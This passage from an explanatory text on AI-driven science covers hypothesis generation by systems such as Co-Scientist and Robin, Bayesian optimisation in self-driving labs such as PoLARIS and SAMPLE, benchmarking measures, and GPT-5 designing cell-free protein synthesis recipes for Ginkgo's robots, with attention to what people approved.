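Brunnsåker and colleagues brought in the language model only at this point, to design the experiment. They waited because, in their tests, language models performed poorly on hypotheses that combined several conditions and sometimes got the direction of an effect backwards.

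The available equipment also shaped the hypotheses. The database included only properties that the laboratory could act on or measure, and a testable hypothesis had to have the form "if we do A, we will observe B", where A was possible with the instruments and supplies at hand. An idea that needed a missing instrument would therefore not have appeared on the list. An action space limits which hypotheses a system generates as well as how it tests them.

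The team evaluated these nine hypotheses. Each percentage is the change in yeast growth per millimole per litre of the added compound, beyond the separate effects of the compound and the stress.

| Added compound | Stress | Predicted resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower (−19.0%) |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower (−4.6%) |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher (+9.5%) |
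| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower (−4.3%) |
| Lysine | Concentrated sucrose | Lower | Higher (+8.9%) |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | Little effect |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | Little effect |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher (+7%) |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No decrease, in existing data |

Three of the nine predictions got the direction of the effect right and passed a control, in which a different amino acid did not produce the same effect. Only one of the three, arginine with caffeine, worked by the predicted mechanism. In the other two, the added compound did not build up inside the cells as the hypothesis required, so the effect may be real but the explanation wrong. Some of the failed predictions were also informative. For instance, lysine protected yeast quite strongly against concentrated sucrose, when the system had predicted the opposite.

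The aminoadipate result came from one of these failures. After glutamate and formic acid interacted in the opposite direction to the one predicted, the software looked for substances in the cells whose levels predicted growth under formic acid. It chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one the laboratory had available, and the robots tested it. The team cautions that the measured rescue may partly reflect a toxic effect that had already reached its limit, because aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast alone. The last hypothesis in the table needed no new experiment because proline had already served as a control, and the existing measurements counted against the hypothesis.

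People prepared stock solutions and reference samples, carried some plates between machines, moved files between computers that had no network connection, and reviewed each proposed experiment for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues report that the software chose the highest-weighted hypothesis for each amino acid, whereas The Brighter Side of News says researchers selected the hypotheses. For the question of permission, the safety review matters more than who made that choice. Most of the experiments were new settings, but aminoadipate is a borderline case because the first round had used only the standard amino acids that make up proteins. The aminoadipate was already on site, and a person could object before the robots used it.

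### Language models that generate, criticise and rank

A language model can propose a hypothesis from the text it was trained on, without a database of yeast facts, but it can produce plausible ideas far faster than anyone can test them. Google's Co-Scientist deals with this by having several copies of the Gemini model, each with different instructions, argue about the ideas (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2026).

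1. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints.
2. A generation agent searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes hypotheses.
3. A reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It quickly discards obviously flawed ideas, checks the others against published work, and breaks the survivors into separate assumptions that it examines one at a time.
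4. A ranking agent sets pairs of hypotheses against each other in a simulated debate and picks a winner.
5. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or repairs the leading ideas, and these go back into the tournament.
6. A further agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the instructions of the others, so the system improves during a run without anyone retraining the model.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200. In the standard formula, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

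E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. With a 200-point lead, A should win about 76% of the time. A surprising win moves the ratings more than an expected one.

Gemini, a language model, picks the winners instead of applying fixed rules as in chess, so a high rating means that Gemini tends to pick the idea over others. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system used more computing time, but that could happen without the ideas becoming any truer. Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank the output of four systems on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would average 2.5, so the preference was slight, and the team says that larger studies are needed.

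The laboratory tests are better evidence. In the largest set, researchers tested existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. One of the three, binimetinib, worked at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in most of the cell lines. But doctors had already tried binimetinib in leukaemia patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment, with limited success. Co-Scientist's contribution was to suggest giving it earlier in the disease.

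For a harder test, the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts selected three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The usual measure of potency is the concentration that halves cell growth, so more potent drugs have lower values.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration that halves growth |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM |
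| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a leukaemia cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the comparison cells. This is promising, but two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the comparison cells. KIRA6 might therefore suit one subtype of the disease and do more harm than good in others. The idea was also only moderately new, as Co-Scientist's own review noted, because researchers had already studied the drug's target in this leukaemia.

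In a second project, on liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver), experts selected three of the top-ranked hypotheses about proteins that control gene activity. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced scarring in organoids, which are small clumps of liver tissue grown from human cells, without being toxic to the organoids. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the US to treat a type of cancer.

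*Nature* published Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, on the same day as Co-Scientist. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) describes a system that joins hypothesis generation to the analysis of experimental data in one workflow. The study addressed dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin proposed helping the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye, to clear debris, and suggested existing drugs that might do so. People tested the drugs, then Robin analysed the data and proposed a follow-up experiment to measure which genes had become more active. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, that experiment pointed to ABCA1 as a possible mechanism.

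The main candidate was ripasudil, which doctors already use and which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. A second was KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm and that nobody has given to humans. FutureHouse (2025) reports support for the findings in primary human retinal cells, which are closer to the living eye than standard laboratory cell lines. No patient has yet benefited. Robin handled more of the research cycle than Co-Scientist, because it analyzed the results and chose the next question, but it could not perform the experiments itself. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a study of the weaknesses of AI scientists, accordingly credits Robin with generating hypotheses but not with fully executing experiments.

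The Virtual Lab divided the labour similarly, but its answer was a set of designs. Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, gave one language-model agent the role of principal investigator and had it run meetings with specialist agents and a critic, while a human researcher supplied the agenda and occasional feedback. The task was to find nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind newer variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of starting from scratch, and built a pipeline of protein-modelling programs to choose the mutations. People then made and tested 92 designs. More than 90% could be produced in soluble form, but only two bound newer variants better than the originals did, which is still a respectable result for a first round.

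### Equations formed while the instrument runs

Co-Scientist and Robin had to wait for people to do the experiments. A microscope under software control can test a hypothesis within minutes, which makes it practical to form new ones during the run. Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2026) tried this on a thin ferroelectric film in *LLM-Guided Open Hypothesis Learning from Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy Experiments*. Ferroelectric materials contain small regions, called domains, whose electric polarisation can be flipped by a voltage. The microscope's sharp tip applied a voltage pulse, and the software measured the flipped domain to find how its radius r depends on the pulse's voltage V and duration t.

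In earlier experiments of this type, people wrote several competing growth laws beforehand and the software identified the best fit, whereas Slautin and colleagues let the software write the laws.

1. The microscope made five measurements with randomly chosen pulses.
2. Symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula instead of fitting one that people supply, produced candidate equations. It repeatedly altered and recombined formulas, favouring those that were accurate and short.
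3. Gemini read the candidates and gave each a score for physical plausibility, with a brief reason. The score determined which equation became the current hypothesis.
4. The software compared that equation with the measurements and picked five more pulses where the equation seemed to be wrong or where the error was uncertain (how software makes such choices belongs with experiment selection).
5. The microscope made the measurements, and the cycle began again with step 2.

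After ten cycles the system had made 55 measurements. The first equations were physically incomplete, but they developed towards laws that agree with the known physics of how domain walls move.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Gemini had access to a summary of established growth laws when it scored the equations. Another language model had written the summary before the run. The procedure therefore favoured familiar physics, and a correct law of an unfamiliar kind might have scored badly without anyone noticing. People had also limited the formulas to basic arithmetic and a few functions such as squares, logarithms and exponentials, though this allowed many more possibilities than a list of five laws.

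The microscope tested its hypotheses without human approval, but its range of actions was narrower than its range of hypotheses. Every pulse was between 1 and 10 volts and lasted between 0.01 and 10 seconds. Even testing an equation that nobody had written down before would require only a new pulse setting.

### Are the ideas original?

The best controlled evidence on originality comes from computer science, where people can carry out an idea by writing a program. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether that advantage held once the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the result. Other experts reviewed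 the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement and effectiveness, and the human ideas then scored higher on many measures. This suggests that a reader's first impression of a machine's idea tends to be too favourable. However, the study covered only one field and used models that are now old, so newer models may do better.

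In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents and actively search for earlier work that the documents had reused without acknowledgement. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one. Ordinary reviewers usually assume good faith and don't search this hard, which may explain why such ideas can seem novel in other studies.

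Biomedical ideas are harder to assess because the judgment depends heavily on what counts as new. Clinical Laboratory International reports that Olivier Elemento, who wrote a commentary on Co-Scientist and Robin, observed that their validated hypotheses mostly recombine facts already in the literature. This is a fair description, but recombination can be valuable. King recounts how, in 1986, Don Swanson connected research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The findings behind his hypothesis had already been published, but no publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome.

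Robin's suggestion provoked a similar argument. FutureHouse said that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration, while people on Twitter replied that the idea was obvious in retrospect. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team agreed that it was no "move 37", the famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. An idea can be obvious in retrospect even if nobody had it before, so a documented earlier proposal would be much stronger evidence against FutureHouse's claim.

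In Co-Scientist's third biomedical test, a research group asked it why certain pieces of mobile DNA in bacteria, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, turn up in surprisingly many species. The group had already worked out the answer but had not yet published it, and gave Co-Scientist little background information. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that the DNA uses the tails of many different viruses to get into new hosts, which matched the group's main finding.

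In Boden's terms, the idea was new to the system but not to history. Calling it an independent rediscovery is reasonable up to a point. The researchers gave Co-Scientist the question but not the answer, and they already knew the question was productive. Choosing a question well can be a large part of a discovery. A fairer test would include many questions whose answers the researchers don't know, and would count the failures.

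Attribution is easier for systems like Adam, because researchers can trace each hypothesis through the search that produced it to the facts it used. A language model's idea might come from its training data, a paper it retrieved, a hint in the request, or a new combination of all three, and the model's own account of the source is poor evidence. A complete record of the exchange would at least show what the users contributed. The Chalmers team keeps such a record by storing every query to its language model along with the reply.

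### Who decided to test the idea

The oncologists passed over 25 of Co-Scientist's 30 suggestions, which is good evidence that they were making a real decision and that the system had supplied only an answer. They chose the drugs and the experimenters dosed the cells, so people carried out the intervention even though the idea came from a machine. The same is true of Robin's eye drugs and the Virtual Lab's nanobodies. If one of these experiments had gone wrong, it would make much more sense to ask why the people in charge had approved it than what the system had been permitted to do.

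The ranking still influenced which ideas were tested. In the liver project and the harder leukaemia test, the experts selected from the top of the list, so an excellent idea in fortieth place would probably have gone untested. Expert selection also isn't built into the system. Google DeepMind (2026) is making Co-Scientist available to individual researchers through a tool called Hypothesis Generation, and some of its users will know less about the subject than the oncologists did.

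Gottweis and colleagues expect that someone will eventually connect Co-Scientist to an automated laboratory. Its top-ranked hypothesis could then go directly to the robots, as Adam's hypotheses did. But Adam could only combine strains and nutrients that people had already approved, while Co-Scientist can propose almost anything it can describe in a paragraph. Its instructions include safety among the criteria for a good hypothesis, but another copy of Gemini applies those criteria. The laboratory would need its own list of permitted experiments before the first run.

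## Choosing the next experiment from fixed options

A list of permitted experiments is usually far too long to run in full. The ten ingredients at five levels each gave nearly ten million recipes, and many laboratories can run a few hundred tests at most. Most self-driving laboratories choose among the options by Bayesian optimisation, which Lee and colleagues describe as the most widely adopted method. It is a statistical method and can work well without using any knowledge of chemistry.

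### How Bayesian optimisation works

The method has two parts. The first is a surrogate model, which predicts the result of any untried setting and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. Many laboratories use a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results, so its uncertainty grows with distance from the settings the robot has already tested.

The other part is an acquisition function, a rule that combines the prediction and the uncertainty into one score for each untried setting. The laboratory runs the setting with the highest score, updates the model with the result and recalculates the scores.

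A common acquisition function is expected improvement. Suppose that higher results are better. A new result above the best one so far improves on it by the difference, and a result below it improves on it by nothing. Expected improvement is the average of that gain over all the results the model treats as possible, weighted by how likely each one is. If the possible results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the average works out as

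EI = (m − b)F(z) + s f(z), with z = (m − b)/s

where

- m is the predicted result for the untried setting (the mean of the bell curve),
- s is the uncertainty of that prediction (its standard deviation),
- b is the best result so far,
- z is how far the prediction lies above b, in standard deviations,
- F(z) is the standard normal distribution function, which here equals the chance that the new result beats b, and
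- f(z) is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve at z.

The first term is the predicted gain times the chance of any gain, and it is negative when the model predicts a result worse than b. The second term is always positive and tends to be large when the model's prediction is uncertain.

Suppose the colour-matching laboratory scores each mixture from 0 to 1, and the best so far scored 0.70. Option A is a small adjustment to that mixture. Option B is unlike anything the robot has tried.

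| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score, m | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Uncertainty, s | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| z | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Chance of beating 0.70, F(z) | 84% | 37% |
| First term, (m − b)F(z) | 0.0168 | −0.0185 |
| Second term, s f(z) | 0.0048 | 0.0566 |
| Expected improvement | about 0.022 | about 0.038 |

The laboratory runs B, even though the model predicts that B will be worse than the mixture it already has. A will probably help, but only by a few hundredths, while B could be much better. If B scores 0.80, b becomes 0.80 and A's expected improvement falls almost to zero. If B scores 0.60, the model lowers its predictions for similar mixtures, and the laboratory may well run A next.

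Running B first depends heavily on s being about right. With an uncertainty of 0.10 instead of 0.15, B's expected improvement would be 0.020 and the laboratory would run A first. The choice also depends on the rule. Probability of improvement uses only F(z) and would pick A. The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of s to m and would pick B with the usual multiple of about two. In NC State's *speeding up scientific discovery* (2026), the chemical engineer Milad Abolhasani describes his group's laboratories as running the experiment with the highest probability of finding the material the group wants. Taken literally, that is closer to probability of improvement, although he may have been simplifying. The people who set up the loop choose the rule, and two laboratories with identical data can run different experiments if their rules differ.

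### PoLARIS: 120 recipes in 12 hours

Abolhasani's group built PoLARIS to make lead-free nanoplatelets that emit light brightly. Nanoplatelets are sheet-like crystals billionths of a metre thick. NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* describes how PoLARIS makes each recipe in a tiny flowing droplet, measures the droplet's light and uses the measurement to adjust the next recipe. There were billions of possible recipes, and PoLARIS made the crystals brighter with 120 experiments in 12 hours.

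People chose the starting chemicals and the objective. The software varied the amounts of those chemicals, the temperature and the reaction time, so each of the 120 experiments was a new combination of these settings. Under the chosen objective, a slightly dimmer crystal that lasted for years would have counted as a worse result, however useful it might be.

NC State contrasts the 12 hours with the years people can take to find a handful of promising materials. The comparison is uneven because the 12 hours don't include building the laboratory or deciding which chemicals to load. The speed is still impressive, and the experiments gave the chemists evidence about how the starting chemicals react with one another.

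PoLARIS can also switch from searching for the best recipe to manufacturing it continuously. The recipe and equipment stay the same, but the quantity of material and the consequences of a mistake are much larger, so approval for a day of droplet experiments does not necessarily cover a production run.

### SAMPLE: proteins from a box of parts

SAMPLE, a system from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, applies the same idea to proteins. In *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024) used it to search for heat-tolerant versions of an enzyme that breaks down sugars. They measured heat tolerance as the temperature at which ten minutes of heating permanently inactivates half of the enzyme.

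People designed 34 gene fragments and the rules for joining them, which allowed 1,352 different enzymes. They also set the test, the goal, the reagents and the six natural enzymes to start from. The software chose which fragments to combine, and robots assembled the gene, produced the enzyme and heated it. A round took about nine hours on the group's own equipment, but the main runs took place in a commercial cloud laboratory.

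Ordinary Bayesian optimisation did poorly in the team's simulations. Many combinations of fragments give an enzyme that doesn't work at all, and a dead enzyme has no heat tolerance to measure, so the model learned nothing from it and could keep choosing others like it. The team therefore added a second prediction, the probability P that an enzyme is active, and scored each candidate as

score = P × (m − m₀ + u)

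where m is the predicted heat tolerance, m₀ is the lowest prediction for any candidate, and u is a margin for uncertainty. An enzyme with an excellent predicted tolerance but a 20% chance of working now scores badly. In simulations with data from another enzyme family, this rule and a similar one needed three to four times fewer measurements than random choice or the standard upper confidence bound.

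The software chose three enzymes per round. After picking the first, it updated the model as if that enzyme's result had exactly matched the prediction, then picked the second, and did the same before picking the third. Without these updates, all three might have been near-copies of the top candidate.

The team ran four copies of the software separately, each for 20 rounds. Every copy found enzymes at least 12 °C more heat-tolerant than the six starting ones while searching less than 2% of the 1,352 options. Many tests were repeats, because the software had to test an enzyme twice before recording it as inactive. About 9% of experiments failed, probably because of errors in handling liquids.

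The four copies had identical instructions, but one found heat-tolerant enzymes by round 7 and another needed 17 rounds. Small errors in measuring the six starting enzymes had led them to different first choices, and the differences then grew. A single run, fast or slow, is therefore weak evidence of how good a loop is. Twice, the quality checks also missed faulty data, and the system recorded a heat tolerance for an inactive enzyme. Rapp and colleagues left these errors in to see what would happen, and the software still recovered.

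When people re-tested the best enzyme from each copy by standard methods, all four were substantially more heat-tolerant than the best natural one, two of them by nearly 10 °C. The improvement was smaller than in the automated tests, which used different conditions.

The whole project took just under six months, including a 2.5-month wait for a delayed shipment. Rapp and colleagues estimate that people would need 6 to 12 months for similar work, so the gain in time was modest. They also point out that 1,352 enzymes is a small search space, which some tests could cover completely.

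### How much faster are these laboratories?

*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure the benefit of choosing experiments this way. The two common measures both compare the loop with a reference method, such as choosing settings at random.

The acceleration factor is a ratio of numbers of experiments:

AF = n(reference) / n(loop)

where each n is the number of experiments that the method needs to reach the same target result. The enhancement factor is a ratio of results:

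EF = y(loop) / y(reference)

where each y is the best result after the same number of experiments. If a loop reaches a score of 0.90 in 10 experiments and random choice needs 60, the acceleration factor is 6. If the best random score after 10 experiments is 0.75, the enhancement factor is 1.2.

Across 42 studies with 63 comparisons, Adesiji and colleagues found acceleration factors from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The acceleration factor tended to be higher when experiments varied more settings at once, which makes sense because random choice does badly in a large space. The enhancement factor usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per setting varied, then fell as random choice gradually caught up. A loop that adjusts four settings should therefore show its largest advantage after 40 to 80 experiments.

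A weak reference method inflates both measures. In the example above, suppose an experienced chemist would have reached 0.90 in 13 experiments and 0.87 in 10. Compared with the chemist, the same loop has an acceleration factor of 1.3 instead of 6 and an enhancement factor of 1.03 instead of 1.2. Random choice was the most common reference in the review. The highest factor, 100, came from comparing a simulated search with random choice for a thin-film laboratory called Ada.

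Random choice can also work better than it sounds. The best of n random experiments has a 50% chance of landing above the 0.5^(1/n) quantile of all possible results. For 60 experiments that is the 98.9th percentile, so 60 random picks have about an even chance of including one of the best 15 or so of SAMPLE's 1,352 enzymes.

The acceleration factor depends on the target as well as the reference. A robot called BEAR searched for tough plastic structures, and its builders compared it with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. BEAR's acceleration factor is 18 if the target is the best result from the grid, and 56 if the target is the best result BEAR reached within a time limit.

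Smart Dope, which makes light-emitting crystals, has an acceleration factor of 37.5 for a different reason. An evenly spread set of 150 experiments reached a light yield of 151%, and the closed loop then reached 158% in four more steps. (The yield can exceed 100% because one absorbed photon can produce two emitted ones.) The factor is 150 divided by 4, but the loop used the data from those 150 experiments. If they are included, the loop needed 154 experiments to reach 158%, and the acceleration disappears. The last four steps may still have been well chosen, but the factor doesn't measure the saving on the whole project.

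Another weakness of the enhancement factor is that it depends on where the scale starts. An enzyme that tolerates 60 °C instead of 50 °C has an enhancement factor of 1.2 in Celsius but 1.03 in kelvin (333 K instead of 323 K). Some studies also use the name for the number of good recipes found compared with the reference, which can give values as high as 23. An enhancement factor is hard to interpret unless the study states which definition and scale it uses.

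Comparisons of optimisers with people are rarer and more informative. Adesiji and colleagues describe one in which Shields and colleagues had 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser try to improve the yield of the same reaction. The results came from a table of earlier experiments. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, probably because they had knowledge that the optimiser lacked. By the fifteenth experiment the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions in the whole space, which none of the chemists found.

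### Can a language model choose better?

A language model might supply that early knowledge. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) lists several ways to add one to Bayesian optimisation. The model can suggest the first experiments, replace the surrogate model, or name a promising region in each round so that the optimiser raises its predictions there. LGBO, a version of the last approach, has a mathematical limit on how much a misleading suggestion can worsen its results. OpenAI went further and had GPT-5 design the recipes itself.

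Hur and Lee propose an agent that would suggest experimental conditions and reduce the number of slow measurements. In their antibody production example, the agent would use published knowledge to suggest promising ranges for temperature, acidity, feeding and other conditions, rank them using past results and remove any that the equipment can't run. In their planned metal-printing laboratory, a quick hardness test, in which a machine dents the surface, can often predict how much pulling force a piece of metal will withstand. The agent would run the slower strength test only when the prediction was too uncertain. The prediction can be wrong if the metal contains hidden pores, which weaken it without showing up in the hardness test.

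Hur and Lee plan to compare the agent with people, random choice, a grid and plain Bayesian optimisation, but they report no measurements, and the metal-printing laboratory is still under construction. The agent therefore has no known advantage over ordinary optimisation yet.

Hur and Lee also point to a serious problem that Gupta, Hartford and Liu demonstrated in 2025. Gupta and colleagues shuffled the experimental results, so that each experiment got the result of another, and checked whether the language model then chose different experiments. The agents they tested often made the same choices anyway. Such an agent may still find good settings, because its training text contains useful facts, but its experiments don't influence what it does next, so the loop isn't really closed. A Bayesian optimiser is less prone to this problem because its formula uses the results directly. Hur and Lee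 therefore want the language model's suggestions and the results to pass through a surrogate model, where people can check what effect each one has.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for the law behind the data, and picks experiments for which candidate laws predict different results.

Suppose a chemical slows down an enzyme, and there are two explanations. It may compete with the enzyme's normal raw material for the same spot, in which case adding more raw material overcomes it. Or it may disable the enzyme in some other way, and extra raw material won't help. With plausible values in the standard equations, the two explanations predict these reaction rates:

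| Amount of raw material | Rate if the chemical competes | Rate if it disables the enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 83 | 45 |

An ordinary measurement error could hide the difference if the experiment uses only a little raw material, but a single experiment with a lot may settle the question. An optimiser set up to find a fast reaction might also happen to choose the larger amount.

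LLM-AutoSciLab works in a cycle.

1. A small language model proposes many candidate laws, and the software groups those with the same structure.
2. A larger model selects a main hypothesis and some alternatives, and suggests where to look for differences between them.
3. If confidence in the main hypothesis is low, the software runs the experiment on which the candidates disagree most. If confidence is high, it runs one that improves the fit.
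4. The software fits the laws to the enlarged data. It also refits them to random resamples of the data, and lowers its confidence if the law changes from one resample to the next.

Kabra and colleagues tested the system on simulated problems. It recovered the correct law in 67.6% of tasks built on altered laws of physics, which a model couldn't have memorized in training. It also recovered 20 of 57 laws about enzymes and 14 of 45 networks of genes that regulate one another. It needed one-fifth to one-half as many experiments as the strongest competing methods.

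That is a considerable saving, but the simulated physics experiments returned exact answers, without measurement error, blocked tubes or ageing chemicals. SAMPLE's four copies diverged because of small errors in six measurements, so noise could easily mislead a method that looks for disagreements between laws. The comparison also tested finding laws rather than good recipes, so we can't infer from it whether LLM-AutoSciLab would have found brighter nanoplatelets than PoLARIS did, or found them sooner. For a fixed list of numerical settings, Bayesian optimisation still has better evidence from physical laboratories.

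### New settings and the same means

Surprisingly, the best enzymes SAMPLE found consisted entirely of natural fragments, even though its options included fragments that people had designed with protein software. Of the seven tested enzymes that contained designed fragments, only two worked, and neither tolerated much heat. The enzymes in SAMPLE's search space differ from one another by an average of 116 amino acids, so a successful combination can be very unlike its neighbours.

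But the robots made every one of them the same way, by joining fragments from the same plate and heating the product in the same machine. Neither SAMPLE nor PoLARIS could order a 35th fragment or another starting chemical. The same limit applies to A-Lab, the inorganic-materials laboratory, insofar as its software chooses among recipes for the robots to run.

The boundary between settings and procedures is less clear. Lee and colleagues report that newer forms of Bayesian optimisation also handle the steps of a protocol. A loop of this kind may therefore produce new procedures as well as new settings. Hur and Lee's choice between a hardness test and a strength test would be a small example.

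A permitted setting can still be dangerous, such as one that mixes bleach with an acidic cleaner. Expected improvement adds to the risk because it gives higher scores to settings with uncertain results, which are often the ones people know least about. The formula has no term for a mixture that overheats, so safety rules like those Chen and colleagues propose have to exclude dangerous settings before the software scores them.

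## Adding materials and tools during the work

A list of permitted options can grow during the work, and the system choosing from it may suggest additions. This happened when OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a February 2026 preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes what the model chose and what people changed during the experiments.

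The aim was a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of cells instead of living cells. Technicians grow bacteria, break them open and keep the liquid, or cell extract, because it still contains the machinery for making proteins. They then add DNA that encodes the protein they want, plus amino acids, salts, an energy source and other reagents. The search used one test protein, superfolder green fluorescent protein. It glows, so a machine can estimate from a well's brightness how much protein the well contains. The amount of protein per litre is the titre, and

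cost per gram = cost of ingredients per litre / titre

so a recipe can improve by using cheaper ingredients or by making more protein.

The recipe to beat came from the laboratory of bioengineer Michael Jewett. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group tested 1,231 recipes and arrived at one with 12 components. Smith and colleagues calculate that this recipe costs $698 per gram of protein, including the extract and the DNA.

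### What GPT-5 could choose

Each experiment was a plastic plate with 384 small wells, and it went through the system like this.

1. GPT-5 wrote a file that listed the recipes for one plate.
2. A validation schema, which is a machine-readable specification of what counts as a runnable experiment, checked the file and rejected it if it broke a rule. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed, because some failed.
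3. Ginkgo's software, Catalyst, turned an accepted file into robot runs.
4. The robots mixed the ingredients, usually kept the plate at 30 °C for 20 hours, and measured its brightness. Software sent the titres back to GPT-5.

The schema fixed the plate's layout, including the controls and three columns of wells with known amounts of protein for calibration. It required four copies of each recipe, which left room for 78 recipes per plate. It also listed the available reagents, the concentration and price of each stock solution, and the volumes the robots could dispense.

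Ginkgo's staff wrote the robot protocols, which fixed 9 of the 20 microlitres in each well (5 of cell extract, 2 of DNA solution and 2 of a basic buffer). GPT-5 could fill the other 11 with any permitted amounts of the listed reagents. The published code, Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface*, includes an example with 16 reagents whose volumes, plus a little water, add up to 11 microlitres.

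This interface is the narrowest kind, a fixed list of settings, although the list is long. The usual way to search it would be Bayesian optimisation with a rule such as expected improvement. An ordinary optimiser scores only the options it is given, but a language model can also note that a useful reagent is missing, as GPT-5 did in the laboratory notebook entries it wrote alongside its designs.

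### The six steps

| Step | Plates | Recipes | What people had changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | (Start) | Working recipes, noisy measurements |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Stock solutions | Lower cost, similar titre |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the reagents GPT-5 had asked for | Lower cost, higher titre |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | More reagents, DNA, extract, tools, published benchmark | Large improvement in both |
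| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported | Further improvement in both |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | How the team scored designs | Similar cost, much higher titre |

In Step 0, GPT-5 had no example recipes and no data, so it relied on what it had learned in training. Its designs produced protein, which surprised people at both companies. But copies of the same recipe on the same plate gave very different titres. On some plates, the typical spread was over 40% of the average. GPT-5 noted the variation in its notebook. Staff then diluted some stock solutions so that the robot could dispense them accurately, and changed others that had been forming solids. The median spread fell to 17%.

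During Step 1, so many notebook entries included suggestions for new reagents that the team asked GPT-5 to rank them. It proposed more than 20 reagents. Staff bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list for Step 2 or Step 3. Most of the enzymes it had suggested were not available, so the robots never used them.

GPT-5 used the new reagents sparingly in Step 2. After that step, staff switched to a different plasmid (the ring of DNA that carries the gene) and improved how they prepared the extract.

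For Step 3, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data-analysis software and the preprint of Olsen and colleagues' paper. The team also sent back more information about each run, such as dispensing errors and actual incubation times. GPT-5 now used more of the added reagents, and many of its recipes had a lower estimated cost than the benchmark in 384-well plates. The team retested the best ones in larger wells and, by hand, in 2-millilitre tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen and usually makes more protein.

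Step 4 continued similarly. For Step 5, the team began grading GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by experts to choose which designs to run. In Steps 0 to 2, another language model, playing the part of a senior scientist, had done the grading. Its scores were not clearly related to success. Costs also fell in Steps 3 and 4, when the team chose among valid designs at random.

The plates in the table add up to 480, the total that Smith and colleagues give for the six steps, but the recipes add up to 28,008 rather than the stated 29,527. Repeats between steps can't explain this, because they would make the total smaller than the sum. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, and Smith and colleagues also use these figures for the whole project. The difference is about 100 plates and 6,500 recipes, or 65 recipes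 per plate, close to the average of 62 in the six steps. The larger count therefore probably includes about 100 similar plates that the step-by-step count leaves out, perhaps pilot runs or plates with unusable data. For the closed loop itself, 480 plates and 29,527 recipes are the safer figures.

### Settings, means and information

| Change | Who proposed it | Who allowed it | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
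| Untried mixtures of listed reagents | GPT-5 | People, through the schema | New setting |
| Additional reagents | GPT-5 | Staff, who bought them | New means |
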